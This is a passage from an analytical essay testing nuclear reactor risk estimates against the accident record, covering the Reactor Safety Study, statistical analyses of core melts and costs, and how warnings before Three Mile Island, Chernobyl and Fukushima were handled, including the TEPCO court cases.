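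Raju uses the Fukushima Daiichi plant to show how badly multiplying failure probabilities can go wrong. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, 12 of them would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 at once. The other was cooled by air, so it didn't need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. When one wave can flood the whole site, the chance of losing the generators depends much more on how often such a wave comes than on how reliable each generator is.

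A competent analyst would not treat 13 generators on one shore as independent, and assessments have included common causes of failure since the 1970s, but the probability of such failures is hard to estimate. If 1 in 20 generator failures at the invented plant come from a cause that stops both machines, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 735, and core damage becomes 3.4 times as frequent. The power cut may also be linked to the other failures. For example, an earthquake that brings down the grid also makes it less likely that anyone will restore it within hours.

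### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked the Atomic Energy Commission for an unpublished report on the consequences of a large reactor accident. The commission refused, but promised a new study. Rasmussen led a team of about 60 people, which examined two reactors in detail. The study took three years and cost about four million dollars.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with its accident probabilities uncertain by a factor of five either way. The team calculated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. In the study's summary, a hundred reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, as often as a meteor would kill that many by striking an American city.

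The meteor comparison counted only people who died soon after the accident. According to the same summary, an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year at first and probably more than 1,000 in total, most of them over a few decades. With a hundred reactors, such an accident would happen about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as the meteor.

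After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a panel of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they could not tell whether the estimated chance of core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, which lowered the estimate. It had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency and had often chosen cautious values for uncertain inputs, which raised it. The panel was sure that the team had understated the uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much.

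The nuclear industry's side thought the panel was too pessimistic about the study's risk estimate, but agreed that the study understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission said it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk. It still wanted its staff to use the method where there were enough data, for example to compare designs.

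Ten weeks later the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. Coolant had escaped through a relief valve that stuck open, which has the same effect as a small break in a pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were a greater danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators focused on, but it had not listed a sequence in which operators misread their instruments and turned off the pumps they needed.

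### What later assessments changed

The 1975 study treated fire only briefly. In March of that year, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and disabled equipment all over the plant. Analysts then developed detailed fire models. A French team later found that the risk during shutdown could be comparable to the risk at full power, the only condition the 1975 study had considered. Crews often take cooling equipment apart during a shutdown, while the fuel still needs cooling.

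Better data lowered some estimates. Siu and colleagues note that early analysts, relying on expert judgement, had set the frequencies of initiating events higher than operating records later supported. A 1990 NRC study of five plants produced risk estimates similar to Rasmussen's but somewhat lower. From 1988 the NRC required every American plant owner to look for weak points in its plants, and all the owners chose to use probabilistic assessments.

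Critics could check the method by comparing those studies for nearly identical plants. Lochbaum (2000), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the Callaway plant in Missouri with Wolf Creek in Kansas, built to the same design. According to the two owners' figures, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee at first came out about 13 times more likely to have an accident than its sister plant Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after some recalculation. The drop from 13 to 2 suggests that much of the original gap came from the analysts' choices, although similar plants can also differ in risk because small differences in wiring or procedures can matter a great deal.

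### The figures claimed for new reactors

Makers of newer reactors claim much lower frequencies. Raju reports that Areva, the French firm that developed the EPR, calculated 7.08 core damage accidents in 10 million reactor-years for that design, or one in about 1.4 million, and that Westinghouse calculated 5.09 in 10 million for its AP1000, or one in about 2 million. Both companies' figures for large releases were roughly a tenth as high. Johnson's core damage figure for a typical American reactor, 1 in 100,000, is 14 to 20 times higher than those for the new designs.

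There are good engineering reasons to expect some improvement. The EPR has more separate sets of safety equipment than older reactors, and the AP1000 can cool its core by gravity and natural circulation, without diesel generators. This removes generator failures from the tree but adds others that are harder to estimate. Johnson explains that a pump either runs or doesn't, whereas natural circulation will certainly happen but may be too weak to cool the core.

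Overlooking a single accident sequence can also make a very low estimate badly wrong. If analysts had missed one that happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the AP1000's true core damage frequency would be about 21 times the calculated one. For a reactor with a calculated frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the same omission would add only a tenth. Raju doubts that anyone understands reactors and their surroundings well enough to justify figures with two decimal places, and that seems right. The calculated frequencies can be tested separately against the accident record.

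### Outside hazards, human decisions and missing sequences

Analysts can count pump failures, but a flood that comes once in several thousand years may be missing from the records. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that methods for tsunamis are less mature than methods for failures inside the plant. Gordon and colleagues report that regulators are still working out how to add up the risk of a site with several reactors.

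Human decisions are hard to fit into a tree. An analyst can estimate how often an operator forgets to open a valve, but it is much harder to list all the mistakes a worried crew might make for reasons that seem good at the time. At Browns Ferry, on the other hand, operators made emergency repairs that no tree would have included. Equipment doesn't always simply work or fail, either. As Lewis and colleagues pointed out, valves leak, and some fires are out in minutes while others burn for hours.

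Nobody can prove that a list of accident sequences is complete. Rasmussen's team admitted this, but thought that its systematic search had made a serious omission unlikely. The uncertainty range that analysts give with a result normally covers only the sequences they included.

Siu and colleagues, answering critics of the method after Fukushima, say that a risk assessment does not predict the future. They compare it to working out the odds for two dice, where seven is the most likely total but the next roll may be something else. In their view, the list of accident sequences is useful for finding weak points, and the frequencies are useful for comparing, say, a burst pipe with a fire. Johnson says that engineers currently use the method more often to rank safety systems by importance than to state a plant's total risk.

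A risk estimate can rank a plant's equipment by importance correctly even when its total accident frequency is wrong. In the invented plant, taking one generator out of service makes core damage 50 times as frequent if failures are independent, and about 15 times as frequent if 1 in 20 failures has a shared cause. Taking the steam pump out of service makes it 3.6 times as frequent in both cases. Under either assumption, inspectors should worry more about the generators than the pump.

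But some comparisons depend on the doubtful assumption that the generators fail independently. Consider an owner who could afford either a third generator or a steam pump that never fails. If the generators fail independently, the third one would cut the chance of core damage by a factor of 50, and the pump would cut it by a factor of only 1.4. If the shared cause stops all three generators, the third one cuts the chance by a factor of about 1.35, which makes the pump slightly better. Comparing a reactor that relies on pumps with one that relies on natural circulation can mislead in a similar way, because the two calculations may have different errors.

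The practitioners' reply also doesn't cover every use of the numbers. A company that advertises one core damage accident in 2 million reactor-years makes a claim about absolute risk, and a regulator who checks a plant against a limit of one in 10,000 relies on the total. Siu and colleagues answer that the NRC never decides on the calculated figure alone but also considers conventional engineering analysis and inspections.

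## Has the accident record matched the calculated frequencies?

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. If each had exactly met the common target of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the fleet would have had one or two such accidents. Raju counted eight, and used them to test the much lower frequencies that companies claim for new reactors.

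### Raju's test

The IAEA publishes no historical list of core damage accidents, so Raju started from 25 cases that two other researchers had compiled. He kept only those at commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted. The eight that remained were two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one at Three Mile Island (1979, though Raju's table wrongly has 1977), one at Chernobyl (1986), one at Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and one at each of three Fukushima Daiichi reactors (2011). Eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is about one every 1,900 reactor-years.

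Raju assumed that every reactor has the same small chance of an accident at every moment, and that accidents happen independently. The number of accidents then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare events. If the accident frequency is λ per reactor-year and the fleet has run for T reactor-years, the chance of exactly n accidents is (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!.

That formula goes from a frequency to a number of accidents, and Raju wanted to go the other way. He used Bayes' theorem, which needs a *prior*, meaning how likely each frequency seemed before anyone looked at the accidents. He chose a flat prior, which treats every frequency up to some high ceiling as equally likely. The probability that the true frequency is no higher than the claimed one then equals the chance, if the claimed frequency were correct, of seeing at least one more accident than was observed.

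Officials at India's nuclear operator estimated the core damage frequency of the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam at 1 in 10 million. That rate implies 0.0015 expected accidents worldwide by 2012. Raju found a probability of about 10⁻³¹ that the true frequency was that low, or 4 × 10⁻²⁴ if the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one. The corresponding probability for the manufacturers' EPR and AP1000 estimates was at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

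Raju rightly warns against taking these numbers literally. The chance that his model is wrong in some respect is far larger than 10⁻²⁴, a point Ord and colleagues make about tiny probabilities in general. The flat prior also counts against the industry. If the ceiling is 1 in 1,000, it assigns only a 1 in 10,000 probability to frequencies below 1 in 10 million before any accident has happened.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the prior, though. If the frequency were 1 in 10 million across the fleet, the chance of at least one accident by 2012 would have been about 1 in 650.

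### Testing the target of one in 10,000

The older target is much closer to what analysts calculated for the reactors that were running. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) reports that American and German studies published between 1975 and 1990 gave averages from 4 in a million to 3.4 in 10,000. The older target also matches the accident record much better, depending on what one counts.

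At 1 in 10,000, the expected number of core damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 1.52. The Poisson formula gives a 22 per cent chance of none, 33 per cent of exactly one and 25 per cent of exactly two. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of three or more. The same sum for other counts and other frequencies gives:

| What counts as an accident | Number by 2012 | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 10 million |
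|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor on Raju's list | 8 | 0.0002 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima | 5 | 0.02 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The fleet missed the target if we count eight accidents, but a count of three doesn't show much either way, since a fleet that met the target would have at least three accidents one time in five. No count is consistent with a frequency of 1 in 10 million.

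The smaller counts leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, where only part of the fuel melted. About 50 kilograms melted in the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent. Raju calls the other five accidents large releases. This favors his argument by including Three Mile Island, where the containment held nearly all the dangerous radioactive material. But all five reactors suffered the kind of damage that a core damage frequency describes.

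Raju thinks it is incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because each of its reactors adds its own years to the total operating experience. He is right about the average frequency. But the Poisson formula assumes that meltdowns are independent, and a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, so counting them separately makes the evidence against the target look stronger than it is. Counting them once makes it look slightly weaker than it is, because if accidents sometimes involve several reactors, a fleet that met the target would have had fewer than 1.52 separate accidents on average.

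Other researchers count core melts differently. Rose and Sweeting count four up to the end of 2011. They include a 1967 melt near Dumfries in Scotland, which Raju leaves out, and treat Fukushima as a single melt. That makes one melt in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548, so the target of 1 in 10,000 lies just inside the interval. A book chapter, *General Conclusions*, counts 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or one in 1,300.

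The result also depends on when accidents are counted, and people tend to count them just after a bad one. At the end of 2010, after some 14,000 reactor-years, the shorter list contained only two accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A fleet exactly on target would have had 1.4, so anyone who compared the figures then would have concluded that the record confirmed the target.

Since Fukushima, the accident record has moved closer to the target frequency. The IAEA put total experience at 20,551 reactor-years in January 2026. According to GZERO Media (2026), no power station accident since 2011 has gone above level 4 on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7. No other commercial core has melted down. At 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number is now 2.06. At that rate, the chance of at least three accidents has risen from 20 to 34 per cent,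 of at least five from 2 to 6 per cent, and of at least eight from 0.02 to 0.13 per cent.

### Old reactors and new designs

Defenders of the industry's figures object that the record combines reactors with little in common. Chernobyl was a Soviet design without the containment building that Western reactors have. Without Eastern Europe, the shorter list has two accidents, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, in about 13,000 reactor-years. A fleet that met the target would have a 37 per cent chance of at least two accidents in that time. At 1 in 100,000, which Johnson gives as typical for American reactors, the chance falls below 1 per cent. However, Johnson's figure describes those reactors after decades of improvement, and the American record alone, with one melt in 4,300 reactor-years, is too short to contradict it strongly.

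Reactors have also become safer with experience, so an average over fifty years may be a poor guide to the current accident frequency. Raju allowed for this by letting the frequency fall exponentially as the industry gained operating experience, by up to a factor of 50 overall. This raised the probability that the present frequency is as low as the core damage frequency claimed for the EPR, but only to about 1 in 100 billion.

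Raju's result depends heavily on his ceiling of 50. If the accident frequency had fallen smoothly by that factor, today's would be about a thirteenth of the average for the whole period, or one accident in some 24,000 reactor-years. Areva claims one in 1.4 million for the EPR. Raju's assumption therefore rules out most of the improvement Areva claims, even before accounting for the accident record.

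Reactor safety may also differ between countries. French reactors had run for 1,874 reactor-years without a large release, and Raju supposed, as an example, that they were twice as safe as those elsewhere. The five large releases on his list then count as if they had happened over twice as many reactor-years, but the probability that the EPR's claimed release frequency is right is still only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. This method would make the claim plausible only if one assumed beforehand that French reactors were thousands of times safer than the rest.

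That is roughly what the makers claim for their new designs, and no EPR or AP1000 had started up by the end of 2012. Raju's calculations don't rule out the claims for newer reactors, although he says they do. They show that gradual improvement in the existing fleet can't have brought the frequency down to 1 in a million, but not whether different cooling systems have produced a sudden large reduction. The only evidence for such a reduction is the maker's own calculation.

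According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), specialists in risk assessment also reply that many assessments cover only normal operation, or only failures that begin inside the plant, so nobody should compare their results with a record that includes an accident caused by a tsunami. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not excuse presenting such a partial figure as a reactor's total risk.

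Raju also argues that the industry doesn't believe its own figures. A 2010 Indian law lets a plant's operator recover some compensation from a supplier whose substandard equipment causes an accident, and caps total compensation at about 25 billion rupees. At one accident per reactor in 10 million years, insuring the whole sum should cost 2,500 rupees per reactor per year, then about $40, but foreign suppliers held up contracts rather than accept the liability. Their refusal is some evidence for Raju's argument, though a company might also fear that a future government would ignore the cap, or that insurers would charge far more than the calculated risk would justify.

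### Accidents measured in money

Meltdowns are so few that some researchers have looked at a wider range of accidents. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, compiled their own list because no authoritative public one exists. They calculated a 14 per cent chance of an INES level 7 accident somewhere in the world in any five years, and a 67 per cent chance of one at level 4 or above. The first figure amounts to about one level 7 accident every 33 years.

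There have been only two large releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but that is more than the NRC's target would lead us to expect. If every reactor had exactly met the target of one large early release in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of two or more large releases in 20,551 reactor-years would be about 2 per cent. This comparison overstates the mismatch a little, because the target covers releases that happen before people can get away, and most people living near Fukushima had left before the worst of the release.

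Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette measured accidents by cost instead, in 2013 dollars. They counted property damage, cleanup, evacuation, lost electricity and fines, plus $6 million for each death. Their 174 events go back to 1946 and include accidents at mines and fuel factories as well as reactors. For accidents costing over $20 million, the number per reactor per year fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then settled at 0.002 to 0.003, which is about one such accident a year across today's reactors.

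The researchers found that the median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Part of that fall may come from operators reporting more of the smaller accidents. But the largest accidents became more extreme relative to the rest. On the curve that fits the later data, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times rarer. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 events.

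This makes an average almost useless. If the curve went on forever, the expected cost would be infinite, because the rare enormous losses outweigh the frequent small ones. The researchers therefore had to assume a largest possible loss. With Fukushima as the maximum, the average yearly loss worldwide is about $1.5 billion, and with a maximum ten times higher it is about $5.5 billion. Nobody has data on accidents worse than Fukushima that would help choose between these estimates.

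In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated an even chance of an accident as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years, and of one as costly as Fukushima within 50. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) lengthened these periods to 30–60 and 65–150 years, with a standard error of about half. Wheatley and colleagues also estimated an even chance of a loss on the scale of Three Mile Island within ten years. That period has now passed, apparently without such a loss, but this is hardly evidence against the model because the odds were even.

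Cost data suggest that calculations are least reliable for the largest accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) estimates that calculations understate the frequency of nuclear accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100, and that of core damage by a factor of three to five. However, a core damage frequency doesn't measure financial losses, which depend on land prices, how many people a government moves and how long it keeps a plant shut.

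### Near misses

Near misses provide much more data than accidents. The 2011 tsunami also badly flooded the Fukushima Daini plant, a few miles from Daiichi. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and its crew managed to cool the reactors. A count of meltdowns leaves out this near miss.

Analysts estimate the probability that each near miss would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. They add these probabilities and divide by the reactor-years of operation. Suppose a fleet has three near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, one with a 1 in 10 chance of ending in core damage and two with a 1 in 100 chance each. The sum is 0.12, so the estimated frequency is 1.2 per 10,000 reactor-years, even though no core was damaged.

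Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, applied this to several thousand reactor-years. They found that the US frequency was high before Three Mile Island, in line with an NRC estimate of 23 in 10,000 for 1969 to 1979, and fell about a hundredfold afterwards. The US average from 1980 on was 0.6 in 10,000. The average for northern and western Europe and Canada was 1.1 in 10,000 over their whole history. For Japan, South Korea and India, it was 1.4 in 10,000 without the events of March 2011 and about 13 in 10,000 with them.

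These results are the best support that experience has given the calculated frequencies. American reactors since 1980 appear to have met the target of 1 in 10,000, and the 2018 study concluded that some may reach 1 in 100,000 where outside hazards are low and safety systems are good. The Japanese figures show how much outside hazards matter.

Evidence from near misses is not fully independent of the calculated frequencies, because analysts usually take the probability that a near miss would have ended in core damage from a probabilistic risk assessment. An assessment that omits a path from a flooded pump room to a meltdown will also underestimate the danger of an actual flood there. Wheatley and colleagues note that the NRC's models left out 30 per cent of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010. For events outside the United States, the 2018 study had to use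 INES ratings, which show only very roughly how close an event came to disaster.

Researchers can also combine the accident record with the calculations. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, started from the reactor record, including near misses, and then treated the Reactor Safety Study's figure as the opinion of an expert who might be wrong. That opinion's effect on the result depended on how credible they judged it to be, and they also allowed for the views of the study's critics.

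A simplified version shows how much the estimate depends on trust in the calculation. Suppose an engineer calculates one accident in 100,000 reactor-years. Someone who largely trusts the calculation might treat it as equivalent to 100,000 reactor-years of experience with one accident. Adding the three observed accidents in 20,551 reactor-years gives 4 in 120,551, or about 1 in 30,000. A sceptic might treat the calculation as equivalent to only 10,000 reactor-years with 0.1 accidents, and adding the same record gives 3.1 in 30,551, or about 1 in 10,000. Raju's flat prior gives the calculation no weight.

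### How long a clean record would have to be

Reactors would have to run without an accident for a very long time to confirm a low accident frequency. If accidents happen at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. So after T reactor-years without an accident, one can be 95 per cent confident that the frequency is below 3/T, a result known as the *rule of three*.

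Showing with 95% confidence that core melts happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years would take 300,000 reactor-years without one. Today's 415 operating reactors would need over 700 years to accumulate that many. Confirming the AP1000's claimed frequency of 1 in 2 million would take about 6 million reactor-years without a melt. The AP1000s now running have accumulated about 40, enough to show only that they melt less than once in 13 reactor-years.

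Politicians and companies often read more into a clean record than this. In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". By the end of 2012 the total was 394 reactor-years, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one serious accident in 130 reactor-years. Raju points out that even if Indian reactors had a serious accident once in 1,000 reactor-years, ten times the usual target rate, they would still have an excellent chance of getting through 394 without one. The chance works out at 67 per cent.

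Refuting a low accident estimate can take much less operating experience than confirming one. Before its 787 airliner entered service, Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. They did so twice in the first 52,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of that was about 1 in 74,000.

The Space Shuttle flew and failed often enough to test estimates of its risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He remarked that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

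NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two of them, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses was 39 per cent at the engineers' estimated rate and less than one in a million at the managers'. The engineers gave Feynman their estimates after Challenger, which may have made them more pessimistic, so the 110 later flights, with one loss, are the better test.

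NASA's analysts later applied probabilistic risk assessment to the whole programme, using what they had learned from the flights. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last.

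## Did those who ran the reactors misjudge warnings they had?

An accident rate can show that reactors melt down more often than engineers calculated, but not whether the people in charge should have foreseen a particular accident. Before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, someone had documented part of what later went wrong. Such a warning doesn't always mean that someone misjudged the risk, because an engineer may estimate a danger correctly but fail to get anyone to act.

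### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. Operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling pipes. The valve was on top of that tank, so water rose in the tank while the reactor was losing it. The crew saw a high level, concluded there was too much water, and turned off the emergency pumps. About 20 minutes later they closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at 9 per cent of full power, and its fuel survived.

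The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, and the crew made the same mistake with the pumps. This time the reactor had been at 97 per cent power. A control panel lamp added to the confusion, because it went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. Nobody shut the backup valve for more than two hours, and by then water no longer covered the top of the core.

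President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, had known about the mistake at Davis-Besse. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, one of its engineers, Bert Dunn, warned colleagues that the Davis-Besse crew had been lucky and that the same error at higher power could uncover the core. He wanted the company to tell its customers not to turn the pumps off too soon. Staff in another department worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the cooling system and asked for a technical ruling. The question passed between staff for months, and no new instructions reached the plants.

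Dunn correctly identified the mistake and the conditions in which it would be serious. He didn't need a probability, because the remedy required little more than a letter to each plant. Valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at the company's reactors before the accident, and no core had melted. Those outcomes looked reassuring on their own, but Dunn had examined why the Davis-Besse incident ended well, and another crew could not count on its reactor being at low power.

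### The control rods at Ignalina

In 1983, physicists starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, found that inserting its control rods to shut it down could briefly raise the power. Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. In the RBMK, the Soviet design used at both Ignalina and Chernobyl, each rod had a length of graphite beneath it. When operators raised a rod fully, water filled the channel below the graphite. When they lowered it again, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs far more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up for the first few seconds. The effect hardly mattered if only a few rods were fully raised, but it could be large if nearly all of them were.

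In 1992 a group of experts that advises the IAEA re-examined the Chernobyl accident. It reported that, after Ignalina, the design institute had told the other plants it meant to limit how many control rods operators could raise fully. The institute never imposed the limit, and the matter seems to have lapsed. Specialists had widely assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

At Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the operators had raised far more control rods than the rules allowed, to keep the power up for a test. When they pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The rules set a minimum number of rods to be left in the core, but the crews thought its purpose was to spread the power evenly. Nobody had told them that with too few rods in the core, the emergency shutdown itself became dangerous.

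In 1986, Soviet officials put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group largely agreed. In its 1992 report, the group put much more of the blame on the design. The operators broke a rule, but they could not have known how large a risk they were taking. The designers knew how the control rods behaved but misjudged how likely a crew was to raise nearly all of them. They also made that misjudgement worse by not telling the crews about the rods, since a crew that knew would have had a strong reason to leave more of them in.

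### The 15.7-metre wave

The Fukushima warning is harder to assess, because experts disagreed about it at the time. In July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published an assessment of the deep-sea trench along the Pacific coast of northern Japan. Three large tsunami-producing earthquakes had struck near the trench in the previous 400 years, none of them off Fukushima, but the Headquarters judged that the next could strike anywhere along it. From that rate, it estimated a 20 per cent chance of another in any 30 years along the whole trench. For a particular stretch, such as the part off Fukushima, it put the chance at about 6 per cent, equivalent to roughly one every 500 years.

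Within days the nuclear regulator asked Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, to calculate the resulting wave. According to a Tokyo High Court judgment, a TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes. The company then consulted one of the seismologists, who had doubts about the assessment, and told the regulator that it would deal with the theory in long-term research. The regulator did not object.

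In 2008, after new rules required every plant to recheck its earthquake and tsunami safety, TEPCO had an affiliated company calculate how high a tsunami could reach at Fukushima. The company moved a model of an 1896 earthquake to the worst position off Fukushima and found that water could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres high. A wall alone would have needed to rise another 10 metres above that ground to keep the water out.

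On 10 June 2008 the engineers presented this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They said the 2002 assessment gave no clear evidence for its claim about Fukushima, but that the claim could not be ruled out scientifically and the experts reviewing the plant would insist on it. That summer Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, which his staff expected to take about three years. Meanwhile the plant would keep operating under the society's existing method, which gave a wave of about 6 metres.

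The figure also reached TEPCO's chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata. In February 2009 a department head told a meeting Katsumata attended that some people thought a wave of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody at the meeting asked why they thought so.

### Was the estimate wrong, or did nobody act on it?

TEPCO also received a study in 2004 that put the chance of a wave reaching 10 metres at reactor 4 at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. It ordered another study in 2009, which put the chance at slightly under 1 in 10,000, but that report arrived at the end of March 2011, after three reactors had melted down.

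Japan's target for core damage from all causes was 1 in 10,000. The High Court warned against comparing the tsunami figures directly with this target, because the tsunami method was unfinished and not every flood would damage a core. But it found that water a metre above the ground could have cut off all power at the first four reactors. If the later estimate was about right, tsunamis alone may have accounted for much of the risk the target allowed.

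In 2004 the civil engineers' society asked six seismologists where these earthquakes could happen. On average, they gave 60 per cent weight to the view that the earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and 40 per cent to the view that they would happen only where they had before. The headquarters graded its own confidence in both the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

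A rough calculation shows how much depended on which estimate TEPCO believed. A court later counted 13.3 trillion yen in losses to the company from the accident. Multiplying that by the yearly chance of a flood gives an expected loss:

| Chance of a flood | Basis | Expected loss per year | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2002 assessment, if every such earthquake flooded the plant | 27 billion yen | 800 billion yen |
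| 1 in 10,000 | TEPCO's later study | 1.3 billion yen | 40 billion yen |
| 1 in 100,000 | TEPCO's 2004 study | 0.13 billion yen | 4 billion yen |

The High Court thought that closing Fukushima Daiichi would have meant closing neighbouring Fukushima Daini too. Together they supplied about 23 per cent of the electricity that TEPCO's customers needed. Replacing it with fossil fuel would have cost at least 400 billion yen a year, far more than any estimate of the expected losses. A sea wall costing 100 billion yen would have been worth far more than its cost on the highest of those estimates and far less on the lowest. On the middle estimate it would have cost two and a half times its benefit, though the British rule on gross disproportion might still have required building it. This calculation leaves out everything that money doesn't cover, and the shareholders put the loss at 23.4 trillion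 yen.

TEPCO had a wide range of estimates and acted as if the lowest were true. That can be reasonable for a short time while someone checks the estimates. It is much harder to defend for almost three years without interim protection, such as spare batteries on higher ground, which most of the estimates would have justified. In 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

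### The executives in court

TEPCO shareholders sued five former executives in 2012 on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them, including Katsumata and Muto, to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen. Of that, 7.08 trillion was for compensating victims, 4.62 trillion for decontamination and 1.62 trillion for decommissioning. The judges found the 2002 assessment credible enough that the directors should have ordered protection promptly. They cleared the fifth, Akio Komori, because measures ordered as late as mid-2010 would probably not have been ready in time.

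On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. It accepted that the directors needed to foresee only a wave slightly above 10 metres, not the much larger one that came. But protection would have taken years to build, and a tsunami could have struck before it was finished. The court reasoned that a danger real enough to require a wall would also require closing the plant until the wall was ready. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a closure to the people who would pay higher bills because of it, and the judges found that it was not.

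The criminal case depended on the same question. Prosecutors had declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel twice voted to indict Katsumata, Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, for professional negligence, according to *News Watch*, the bulletin of the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019. Katsumata died in 2024, and on 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) made the other two acquittals final. It found no error in the lower courts' view that the 2002 assessment did not show a realistic possibility of a wave above 10 metres.

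The High Court reasoned soundly about closing the plant, but it required the same strength of evidence for every cheaper precaution. Under that standard, a director with moderately good evidence of a flood, but not enough to justify a shutdown, would have no legal duty to do anything. The shareholders had argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The judges replied that nobody at the time considered watertight doors enough without a wall, and that the reactors would still have had to stop during the work.

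Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant further down the coast, did take partial measures. Between December 2008 and September 2009 it built up an embankment and fitted flood doors and barriers, partly to protect against a wave larger than the one it planned to use in its safety review. The High Court noted that the doors did not make the buildings properly watertight, and it did not think the company had acted because it expected a disaster. The court may be right about the motive, but in that case the company took precautions without being convinced that a disaster was coming.

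Hamabe, a law professor in Tokyo, sides with the District Court in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. He argues that the directors received the information and looked for other experts whose opinions would justify delay. He thinks the High Court's ruling may teach directors that they will never have to answer for neglecting precautions. The High Court judges seem to have had some sympathy with this concern, because they added that courts should consider holding directors to a stricter standard in future. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, told Nuclear Engineering International that the ruling "allows a recurrence of the nuclear accident", and the shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court.

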